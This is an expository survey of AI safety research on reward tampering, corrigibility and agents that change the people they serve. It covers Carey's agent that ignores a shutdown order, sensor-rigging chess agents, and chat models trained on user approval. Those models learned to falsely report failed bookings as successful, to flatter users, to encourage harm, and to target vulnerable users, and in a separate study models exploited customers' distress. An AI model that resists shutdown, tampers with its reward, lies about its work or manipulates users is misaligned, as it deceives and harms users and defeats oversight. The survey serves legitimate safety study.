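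The assumed model of human error can create another reason to withhold information. Many researchers use Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), so that larger differences in value lead to fewer mistakes. Emmons and colleagues imagine a user choosing between two settings for a command. The wrong setting is worth 0 and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary says only which setting is better, while the full manual also gives its value. With β = 1, the user's expected results are:

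- Summary: 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) = 3.93
- Full manual: ½ × [1 × e/(e + 1)] + ½ × [7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1)] = 3.86

The assistant shows only the summary because its model predicts that users will choose carelessly if they learn that little is at stake. If real users don't behave this way, the assistant has kept information from them for no benefit.

### Errors outside the agent's uncertainty

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) argues that an agent uncertain about what people want can have a reason to accept their instructions, because the instructions are evidence of what they want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects that this protection disappears if the programmers make a mistake in the part of the reward function that the agent takes for granted.

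In Carey's example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have written 2 + 52θ by mistake. The agent knows that θ is uncertain, but doesn't consider that the formula might be wrong. The human first recommends an action. If the human always recommends the better action, the results are as follows.

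| θ | Formula | Probability | Agent's action | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 0.50 | Risky | 2 |
| 1 | Correct | 0.45 | Safe | 1 |
| 1 | Sign error | 0.05 | Risky | −50 |

The expected value is 1 + 0.45 − 2.5 = −1.05, and no other way of giving recommendations makes it positive. A shutdown instruction partway through doesn't help, because when θ is 1 the faulty agent values continuing at 54, so it ignores the instruction and continues.

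This doesn't contradict the guarantee for direct learning. The faulty agent has no reason to tamper with the human's recommendations, because they don't affect its choice. The theorems about accepting instructions assume that the agent's beliefs about the true reward are correct, and here more evidence about θ can't correct them. Carey adds that a wrong prior would cause the same problem.

Carey also considers an agent that obeys every instruction for a trial period and acts independently only if its model has predicted those instructions well. The trial catches some errors. But suppose the agent's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The agent will predict the instructions perfectly during the trial and then always carry out the bad action.

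If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to shut down when told to, the human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the agent ignores the advice. The expected value rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. However, a faulty agent will avoid the place where it might receive the order if it can. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check rigorously and that the agent has a slight incentive to keep. The module would have to work even if the rest of the agent's objective were wrong, and Carey doesn't show how to build it.

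### The sealed envelope

The counterfactual design avoids the need for a rule linking behaviour to preferences. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with three instructions to an agent:

- Maximise the reward function that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise the reward function that will be in this envelope in an hour.
- Maximise the reward function that would have been in this envelope in an hour if we had not turned you on.

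An agent that follows the first instruction can't change its objective, because the note already exists. The second instruction lets the agent write its own note. Under the third, the agent can still put a note in the envelope, but doing so won't change what would have been there otherwise.

Designers can convert any learning process in this way. They choose a default policy π, which the agent need not follow. For each possible environment μ, they consider the histories h that π would produce and the reward functions R that people's feedback would lead to after those histories:

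P(R | μ) = sum over h of P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h)

The agent's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side, so the process is uninfluenceable, meaning its result depends only on facts the agent can't change. The agent then tries to maximise this reward function in the real world. Everitt and colleagues show, under the same three assumptions as before, that the agent's only possible reason to influence the real feedback is to make that feedback more informative about the feedback the agent would have received under π.

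Suppose the default policy on the board with two switches is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user responds to visits can predict that following this policy would have produced a reward function favouring diamonds, so it collects the diamond without visiting the user. Stepping on the parameter tiles would change the stored reward function but not the one the agent is trying to maximise.

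The agent can learn to make such predictions from experience if people's feedback depends on circumstances in a stable, discoverable way. This is an important advantage over direct learning, because the agent can observe feedback but not preferences. But the prediction becomes harder as the real world grows more different from the imagined one. An agent that had spent a year changing how an office works would have to predict what the staff would want if it had never changed anything.

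### Choosing the default policy

Someone other than the agent has to choose the default policy, and that choice can determine what the agent learns. In Armstrong and colleagues' career gridworld, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so the agent adopted whatever she would say. If she would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a default policy of walking to the father would send the agent to the stethoscope, for a reward of 0.9, instead of the money, for a reward of 9.9. A default policy that visited neither parent would leave the agent with an equal mix of the two reward functions, whatever the parents thought, so it would always take the money. All three versions are uninfluenceable, so this property doesn't help in choosing between them.

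A default policy that does very little produces very little feedback. Imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose default policy is to stay in its dock and answer questions. One night the robot actually cleans at three in the morning, and its owner tells it never to do that again. The owner would not have thought of this rule if the robot had stayed in its dock, so the rule isn't part of the robot's objective. The robot may understand the complaint and still clean at three the next morning. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual agents can ignore real corrections like this one.

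The designers could choose a default policy that cleans at various times and sees how the owner reacts. This policy would prompt more of the corrections that matter, but it would also influence the owner more, which the default policy is supposed to avoid. A direct learner would handle this complaint better because it can treat any sincere statement as evidence, but it can also wrongly dismiss a correction that is uninformative under its likelihood.

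### Rewards that must agree with predictions

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the convenience of reward, so their agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function u. A reward of 1 in state s rules out every utility function that does not give that state a value of 1. The agent uses two sets of probabilities:

- B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s, taking into account anything it has done to its sensors.
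- C(u) is its prior probability for each utility function. From this it calculates C(r | s), the total probability of the utility functions that give state s the value r.

If the sensors are working normally, B and C should give the same probabilities for every reward. If the agent has rigged its sensor to always report 1, B(1 | s) is 1, while C(1 | s) is still the probability that s is really worth 1.

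The agent values an action by the utility it expects after learning from the reward:

V(a) = sum over s, r and u of B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

Without further restrictions, this agent is no better than an ordinary reward maximiser. Every utility function consistent with the evidence gives s the value r, so the average over u is r and V(a) is the expected reward. The agent gains by producing evidence for whichever utility function is easiest to satisfy.

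This happens because B correctly predicts what a tampered sensor will report, while C takes the report at face value. A direct learner uses a single set of beliefs for both purposes, so it doesn't have this conflict. Everitt and Hutter considered building their agent that way, but feared that designers would find it too hard to specify how each possible state of the sensors distorts the reward. They instead restrict the agent to consistency-preserving actions. An action qualifies if every state s that it might lead to satisfies

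B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

The proof that this removes the incentive is short. For any such state, the expected probability of a utility function u after the reward arrives is

sum over r of B(r | s) · C(u | s, r)

= sum over r of C(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

= C(u) · sum over r of C(r | s, u) = C(u)

The second line replaces B with C and applies Bayes' rule. The last step holds because, for a given u, the probabilities of the possible rewards add up to 1. Substituting the result into the formula for V(a) leaves

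V(a) = sum over s and u of B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The reward has disappeared, so the agent can gain only by bringing about better states. It can still learn from the reward it actually receives, but it can't choose an action because it expects that action to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change how likely you think it is that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

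### Losing a chess game on purpose

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the rule with a chess player that can reach a neutral position or lose. The rewards are −1, 0 and 1. The agent considers two utility functions, of which the first is the true one:

| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1. This reward is possible only under u₂, so the agent becomes certain of u₂ and values the lost position at 1. With the restriction, it values the neutral position at 0 and the lost position at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it avoids losing.

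Both utility functions give the neutral position a value of 0, so C(0 | neutral) = 1. In the lost position, C(−1 | lost) = 2/3 and C(1 | lost) = 1/3. The rule permits a change to the sensor only if the agent's predictions B match these probabilities.

| Sensor | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Permitted | Permitted |
| Always reports 0 | Permitted | Forbidden: B(0) = 1, C(0) = 0 |
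| Swaps 1 and −1 | Permitted | Forbidden: B(1) = 2/3, C(1) = 1/3 |
| Always reports 1 | Forbidden: B(1) = 1, C(1) = 0 | Forbidden: B(1) = 1, C(1) = 1/3 |

Everitt and Hutter say that the agent may use the second and third sensors with any action, but their definition forbids both in the lost position. This mistake in the example matters because an agent that could lose and swap the rewards would expect 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3. That is better than the 0 it gets from the neutral position, so it would lose on purpose. The theorem is unaffected because the definition rules out this action.

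There are 27 ways to map three rewards to three rewards. The rule permits nine of them in the neutral position and three in the lost one, and none of these changes a reward that the agent thinks the judge might issue there. But a swapped sensor that makes no difference in a neutral position could mislead the agent in a later game. The theorem doesn't cover later games, because it concerns an agent that acts once and receives one reward. If the two utility functions were equally likely, the rule would also permit the swap in the lost position, since B and C would both be 1/2 for each reward. The agent would gain nothing from the swap, but if it made the swap anyway, it would learn the wrong lesson.

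### The 20-state experiment

Everitt and Hutter also tested their agent in a small simulation with 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor conditions. The sensor could work normally, reverse the sign of every reward, always report −3 or always report 3. The agent could move directly to any state, and it considered ten possible utility functions.

An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The consistency-preserving agent recovered C accurately from its predictions and restricted itself to permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with normal sensors. The rule usually excluded even the sign-reversing sensor because the prior was not symmetrical. The test confirms that the rule works when an agent can list every state and calculate exact probabilities, but does not show whether a large neural network could use it.

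The researchers had to tell the agent that two of the states had normal sensors. In such states B and C must agree, which gives equations for the unknown probabilities C(u). In the chess example, one suitable state is enough. If the agent predicts a reward of −1 in the lost position with probability 2/3, C(u₁) must be 2/3. The neutral position would not help, since both utility functions give it the same value. With ten utility functions and seven possible rewards, the simulation needed at least two such states.

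A real agent would rarely satisfy the rule exactly, because approximation errors would make its two sets of probabilities differ slightly and nearly every action carries a small risk of a sensor fault. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one permitted action exists and leave open how much the rule can be relaxed. For a single action, a small tolerance seems manageable. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and B and C never disagree by more than 0.05 about the probability of any set of rewards, the expected reward can differ from the expected utility by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. Over many steps, small gains from tampering could add up.

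If the set of utility functions includes one that values whatever reward the agent observes, no evidence will count against it, because it fits every reward, whether the sensor is normal or altered. Everitt and Hutter's full guarantee therefore requires utility functions that ignore the condition of the sensors.

### Specification and cost

| | Direct learning | Counterfactual reward | Consistency-preserving agent |
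|---|---|---|---|
| Designers must supply | A prior over objectives and a rule linking them to behaviour | A default policy and a way to learn how people give feedback | A prior over utility functions that matches predicted rewards when sensors are normal |
| Main computing cost | Planning while uncertain about the objective | Predicting a second, imagined course of events | Checking every state an action might lead to |
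| Typical failure | Misreads what people do | Ignores corrections that the default policy would not have prompted | Finds few or no permitted actions |

Researchers have most closely studied how much computation direct learning requires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best joint strategy is equivalent to a planning problem for one agent under partial observation. However, each step of that problem requires choosing what the human would do for every possible objective. With three human actions and 20 objectives, there are 3²⁰ such choices, or about 3.5 billion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows the objective. The remaining problem is still hard. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2014 proof that choosing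 an assistant's best action when the goal is hidden from it is PSPACE-complete, even if nothing happens by chance, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.

Approximate methods can do much better than this suggests. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Their assistant uses a neural network to predict the goal and the player's next action, then searches through possible plans. With a simulated player, it built 27% of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 200 to 158. A standard learning algorithm built at most 7%, even with adjustments to help it. People who played with Laidlaw's assistant rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, Laidlaw's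 assistant removed others like them.

This is good evidence that direct learning can be feasible, but the experiment didn't test the incentive to manipulate. The assistant could only move around and place or break blocks, so it couldn't deceive or threaten the player. Training also relied on the game to compare each block with the true plan. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with a second model judging whether the assistant has completed a task that only the simulated user and the judge can see. The assistant would then gain no reward by fooling the user, though it might still gain some by fooling the judge.

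Some new versions of the problem also reintroduce an observed reward. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), a human and an assistant play repeatedly, and the assistant sees the reward after each round but never the preference behind it. The reward gives the assistant more to learn from than human behaviour alone. But if the assistant could alter the reward signal, its designers would need further protection, such as Everitt and Hutter's rule.

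To limit the damage if one of these learning processes goes wrong, Everitt and colleagues propose combining uninfluenceable learning with the TI-ignoring design. The agent then has no incentive to stop people from replacing its learning process. If the agent starts to disregard valid corrections, its users can install a process that always returns the current reward function, and then correct that function directly. They need a way to install the replacement that doesn't depend on the faulty process.

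## When the agent can change the people whose values count

The learning designs above treat what people want as a fact that the agent can discover but not alter. People's wants do change, however, and an assistant that talks to someone every day may help change them. If an agent's score depends on how satisfied people are, the agent can raise it by giving them what they want or by getting them to want something easier to provide.

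An agent can change what people want without falsifying any data. Its sensors work, its reward function is intact, and people sincerely report that they are satisfied. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. Alice ends up ordering fast food and is truly satisfied, though the outcome might have horrified her when she made the original request.

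### A modelling agent that never acts

Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) proposed a design to address this problem. People can't write down their own values accurately, so an AI system would have to learn them statistically, as translation programs learn a language from examples. Only a powerful system could learn those values, but a powerful system isn't safe until it has learned them. Hibbard therefore divided the work between one agent that models the world without acting in it and another that uses the finished model to act.

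The modelling agent receives a history h and, as in Hibbard's earlier model-based design, looks for the program q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q). It reports this program and does nothing else. To learn how people respond to an AI system, it needs a history that includes an AI system's actions, so many separate "surrogate" agents, with roughly human abilities, talk to people on its behalf. In his 2015 book, Hibbard adds that each surrogate talks to only one person and never to other surrogates, so none of them can build a model of society. The finished model contains a simulated version of every person, including that person's values.

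Hibbard proves that the search for the best program ends if every candidate has finite memory. A program of n bits that stores the observations and replays them fits the history perfectly. Its score is 4⁻ⁿ, because in this version of the design each extra bit divides the prior by four. Any longer program scores less even if it also fits perfectly, so the agent only has to check programs of up to n bits. That search is still far too long to carry out for any realistic history.

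He also proves that the modelling agent will report its model accurately and take no unintended action. The quantity the agent maximises depends only on h and q, and h is complete before the computation begins. No report can change h, so the agent can't improve its score by reporting anything except the best program. The agent also doesn't predict what people will do with the report, so it can't choose a report for its effects.

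The proof is valid, but it mostly restates the definition of a program that computes a maximum and prints the answer. The greater risk is in the parts of the design the proof doesn't cover. The surrogates do act, and Hibbard assumes they are safe. A surrogate that talks to someone for months could shape that person's values, and the modelling agent would then record the changed values. The proof also concerns an exact computation on one completed history. If engineers instead trained a neural network over many rounds and rewarded it for its total accuracy, its early reports could influence the people who supply the later data. The network might then get more reward by making those people more predictable.

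### Asking today's people about tomorrow's world

The acting agent uses the model to score possible futures. It could do this by asking the simulated people in each future to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. But then it would have a reason to change people so that they give high ratings.

Hibbard therefore takes the ratings from simulated people, modeled as they were before the acting agent starts work. The agent runs two copies of the model, one stopped in the present and the other at the end of a possible future. A simulated person in the present explores that future through interactive sights and sounds, then rates it. Suppose the agent can either improve Alice's life or persuade her to accept a worse one. She would rate the improved life 0.7 both now and later. She would rate the worse life 0.2 now, but 0.95 after being persuaded. An agent that used future ratings would persuade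 her, while Hibbard's agent would improve her life.

The utility of a future is

U(future) = average over people d in D of f(rating of the future by the present d)

The list D contains the people alive when the acting agent starts work. If it also included people born later, the agent could raise the average by creating people who are easy to please. For example, if 100 people give ratings of 0.5, adding 900 people who rate everything at 1 would raise the average to 0.95.

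The function f gives more weight to improvements for people with low ratings. Hibbard requires only that f always increase, but less and less steeply. If f(x) = (3x − x²)/2, for example, raising someone's rating from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.125 to that person's term in the average, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.065. In his book, Hibbard considers a stricter rule, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, that counts only the lowest rating. He rejects it partly because, if nothing could satisfy one person, the agent would gain nothing by helping others.

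The weighting gives minorities limited protection. Suppose 1,000 people all rate their future at 0.6, and the agent could raise everyone else's rating to 0.61 by ruining one person's life, which would reduce that person's rating to 0. With this f, the loss is 0.72 and the total gain is about 8.9, so the agent would do so unless enough of the others object to a world in which this happens. Hibbard acknowledges that this could allow a tyranny of the majority and says that how much protection minorities get depends on the choice of f.

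### Does the design prevent extinction?

Hibbard infers that the acting agent will not cause human extinction. Every sane person rates extinction close to the minimum, so the utility function does too, and the agent acts only to increase utility. He applies the same reasoning to anything a large majority of people would abhor.

The argument works if the agent knows that an action will cause extinction and has a better alternative, but it doesn't rule out risking extinction. Suppose a cautious plan leads to a future with utility 0.6. An ambitious plan has a 90% chance of a future with utility 0.95 and a 10% chance of extinction, with utility 0. The expected utilities are 0.6 and 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the agent chooses the ambitious plan. People could prevent this by rating every tolerable future close to 1, but nothing in the design leads them to do so.

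The inference also requires accurate predictions and ratings. A simulated person sees only a short interval at the end of each possible history, so a society that is about to collapse may look pleasant to them. Hibbard suggests giving distant consequences almost as much weight as near ones, which helps if the agent can predict the collapse.

Hibbard does not prove that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He concedes that imagining a life differs from living it, and that human values don't satisfy the conditions for a utility function. He calls the design "intrusive and manipulative", though he expects any superhuman AI to be so. He also thinks people who use AI as a tool in military and economic competition pose more danger.

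### Frozen values or updated ones

The most serious limit is that an agent that keeps using the frozen ratings will eventually serve values that nobody holds any more. In his book, Hibbard asks whether anyone would want the present world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He concludes that outdated values are a bigger risk than letting the utility function evolve, so the agent must periodically update its ratings and its list of people.

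If updating the list removed people who had died, the average rating would rise whenever a dissatisfied person died, which could give the agent a reason to kill. Hibbard keeps the dead on the list with a rating of 0.

An agent that maximises its present utility function also has a reason to prevent updates to that function, as the TI-considering agent did on the board with two switches. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) looks for a way to avoid both fixed values and an incentive to change people. His agent calculates how valuable its past actions turned out to be, adds these values to its history, and learns to predict the value of its next action. Its behaviour therefore depends on whose ratings it uses to value its past actions.

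If the agent rates each action by the values people held just before it, the ratings keep up as human values change. But Hibbard says this gives the agent an incentive to alter people. If it instead rates all past actions by the values people held on a single date, it can't learn that changing people raises its ratings. However, the designers would have to move that date forward from time to time, and the agent may try to remove the part of its program that allows this.

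Hibbard chooses to let the ratings keep up and adds a penalty. For each action, the agent compares two ratings of the same later events:

δ(n) = rating by people at time n − rating by people just before the action

A positive δ means people have changed in a way that makes them rate the events more highly. The action gets a value of 0 if it fails a test on these differences. Hibbard proposes three possible tests, shown here for an action with differences of −0.3, 0 and 0.2 over the next three steps.

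| Test | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No difference is positive | The last one is 0.2 | Fails |
| The sum is not positive | −0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = −0.1 | Passes |
| The sum is not positive when later differences count more | 1 × (−0.3) + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.3 | Fails |

The example could describe either a campaign that people resent at first and later come to accept, or a music course. The tests can't distinguish manipulation from education, so the stricter ones would discourage both.

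Hibbard describes δ as the increase in value attributable to the action, but it compares people before and after the action instead of with and without it, so it includes changes the action did not cause. A child who grows up to appreciate an early bedtime would count against the agent even if the agent had no influence on the child. A general decline in people's contentment could also hide a manipulation that made them easier to please.

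Hibbard also doubts anyone could prove that the penalty prevents future manipulation, because the agent has to generalise from penalised actions in its past. He suggests estimating the probability of failure instead.

### Leaving out gains that pass through a person's opinions

A more precise method is to ask what the person would have been like if the agent had acted differently. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this idea to "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard for designers to write a reward for and easy for an agent to harm by deliberate influence. One example is a user's political opinions, which designers may be unable to rank or may think it wrong to rank.

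Write Z for the delicate variable. The agent chooses a default action and scores every possible action a as follows:

Score of a = expected reward if the agent does a, but Z develops as it would after the default action

Because Z is the same for every action a, the score excludes any gain that an action would produce by changing Z. In a causal influence diagram, this amounts to removing the arrows from the agent's actions to Z.

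In the earlier recommender example, the heated post got more clicks only because it agitated the user. If the default is a mild post, the agent scores both posts as though the user were relaxed. The heated post is then worth 0.3 and the mild one 0.4, so the agent chooses the mild one. But if the default is a heated post, the agent scores both as though the user were agitated. The heated post is then worth 0.7 and the mild one 0.5, so the agent chooses the heated one. The agent has no incentive to agitate the user in either case, but in the second it does so as a side effect.

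Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent fetching an ice cream. The long route earns 1 because the ice cream melts. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can shove that person into a river. An ordinary agent shoves the person and takes the short route. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate scores the short route as though the person were still blocking it, so it takes the long one.

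If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as useful flexibility, since the agent can adapt to a change it had no incentive to cause. The method removes a motive for harming the person, but the objective still gives the agent no reason to help them out of the river.

In a larger test, the researchers simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and those who clicked became more likely to return. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as something the system could legitimately earn. They tried three estimates of the default: keeping interests as they were at the start, assuming a simple natural trend, and simulating a recommender that chose at random. All three slowed the drift in users'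 interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer.

The drift didn't stop, because in this simulation even random recommendations changed people's interests. Farquhar and colleagues therefore state an assumption that they say earlier work had left unacknowledged, which is that the delicate variable must be stable. This means that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because people already encounter influences from many directions. That argument is less convincing for a system that becomes someone's main source of information.

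Designers also can't measure this objective with ordinary experiments, except for effects over a single step. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the agent's influence, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They must also decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

### Which self should do the scoring?

Every proposal so far chooses some version of a person to judge the outcome. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make this choice. They extend the Markov decision process so that a person's evaluation depends on a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world.

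In their main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer. Bob's original self values the exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he values each further exposure at 100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, its total after three exposures is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. It therefore converts him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. If only his final self's rating counts, converting him gives the system a higher score even over a single step.

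Freezing Bob's original values prevents this, but it causes the opposite problem if he is already a believer when the system arrives. The system then keeps him a believer, and would try to convert him again if he lost interest.

Frozen values can also lead an agent to change someone. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that uses his original values encourages him to write. Living as a poet then makes him averse to poetry, and he rates his new life at −10 per step. The assistant had no incentive to cause this change, which came with the life he originally wanted. Hibbard's acting agent could make the same mistake, because it relies only on the present Derek's judgment of the result.

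| Criterion | Whose values count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores objections from every earlier self |
| Initial | The person at the start | Locks in old values and can still change people |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop better values, and can still change them |
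| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the AI must leave their natural development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | Can still reward quick influence, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | A self that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which self is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

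Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the permitted policies, it selects one that no other policy can improve on for one self without being worse for another. A language course could pass if both the beginner and the fluent speaker are glad of it. Bob's two selves disagree so strongly that the system may do nothing.

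The table covers only eight criteria, so a better one could exist. But Carroll and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt it. They show that the same mathematical model can describe an objectionable influence or a welcome one, depending on the story that goes with it. The equations for Bob's conversion could also describe a person who at first dislikes something and later has good reason to be glad of it. As with Armstrong's button, the formal description doesn't include the fact that decides the case.

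Later work has tried to identify which changes an agent should respect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preference, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. A change is legitimate if it reflects well-formed preferences. To apply the distinction, designers need to know why someone's preferences changed, which ratings alone don't show. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), alignment methods still commonly target a fixed set of values, and personalised assistants use whatever preferences they currently infer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects, much as Hibbard did, that a snapshot of preferences may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. It proposes borrowing models of changing preferences from economics and political science.

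### Chat models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran the first substantial experiment on this incentive in chat models, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, the chat model held conversations, received ratings and was then trained on the best- and worst-rated examples.

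The researchers built four settings. In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful desires, and the model learned to encourage violence and drug use. In conversations about politics, it learned to agree with even extreme views. As a booking assistant, it learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the software had failed, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. In the last setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

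Only the advice setting is close to the problem Hibbard and Carroll studied. The therapy and politics users already held the views the model endorsed, and the booking assistant deceived people without changing what they wanted. The advice setting rewarded influence because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity and then gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that this was unrealistic. Their results are therefore stronger evidence of flattery and deception than of changed values.

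Most strikingly, when only 2% of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. Many of these descriptions portrayed the user as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the model still targeted these users when the descriptions lacked such explicit cues. Targeting earns the most reward because the model can please both groups only by treating them differently.

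Targeting also made the problem hard to detect. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from lying to subtler attempts to talk users out of their trips.

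When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate. But an overseer looking for openly malicious reasoning would usually have missed the behaviour.

The experiment had no real users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) has since examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

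This supports an important assumption of the 2024 experiment, that some real users reward responses that may harm them. It doesn't show that training on approval caused the responses. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and supplies a reward in training. Its designers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher.

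In real conversations, some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it at once. Most users who adopted false beliefs and acted on them expressed continued belief rather than regret. The final-self criterion, which asks people afterwards whether they approve, would therefore catch some of the first kind of harm and miss much of the second.

Researchers still disagree about how much of a model's flattery comes from training on human feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But it also cites evidence that some models flatter users before any such training, a result that didn't hold for OpenAI's models.

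Newer models can exploit vulnerable people if a company tells them to sell something. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden instruction to promote whichever of two options they would normally advise against. In one case, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model always recommended the refund without the instruction, but when given the instruction, it used the customer's money troubles as a reason to take the voucher.

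Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option. The other, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1% of its replies. Twelve models used a customer's distress or financial strain to promote the option. In the nine open models, mentioning money troubles raised the rate of such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more than saying that money was no issue. The study shows that most of the models can use a disclosed weakness without special training, whereas the model in the 2024 experiment acquired this ability through reward. The study isn't evidence that the models learned to manipulate people for approval, because they were following an instruction.

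Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors that identified exploitative sales pressure with 79% accuracy from the reply alone. General-purpose models asked to judge the replies averaged at most 62%. The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training examples.

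## Training with separated feedback or a short planning horizon

In reinforcement learning, the score normally arrives after the action, so an action can alter its own score. For example, the simulated users who taught a chat model to flatter them were rating replies that had already influenced them. Most of the designs described so far address this problem by giving the agent a new objective or a new way of learning one. Researchers have also tried keeping the observed reward and changing the training. They either collect feedback that the agent's latest action can't have distorted, or train the agent on one step at a time, so that it gains nothing by setting up ways to manipulate later rewards.

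### When each state reports only on itself

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adds a corruption function to the Markov decision process. In a state s with intended reward R(s), the agent observes C_s(R(s)), where C_s is the corruption function for that state. In most states, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C_s turns every reward in that state into 1. The model covers broken sensors, software bugs and deceived supervisors because it describes how the observed reward differs from the intended one, whatever the cause.

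If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can do well in every possible world. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. The readings may be correct, or both may be inverted. The robot sees the same numbers in either world, so it must behave the same way in both. If it spends a fraction p of its time in the shower, its true reward per step averages p in one world and 1 − p in the other. Always staying in the better room would earn 1. So in at least one world the robot loses at least 0.5 per step, compared with a loss of 1 for always staying in the worse room.

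The general theorem shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Regret is how much less intended reward an agent gets than one that knows its environment. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, as in the example.

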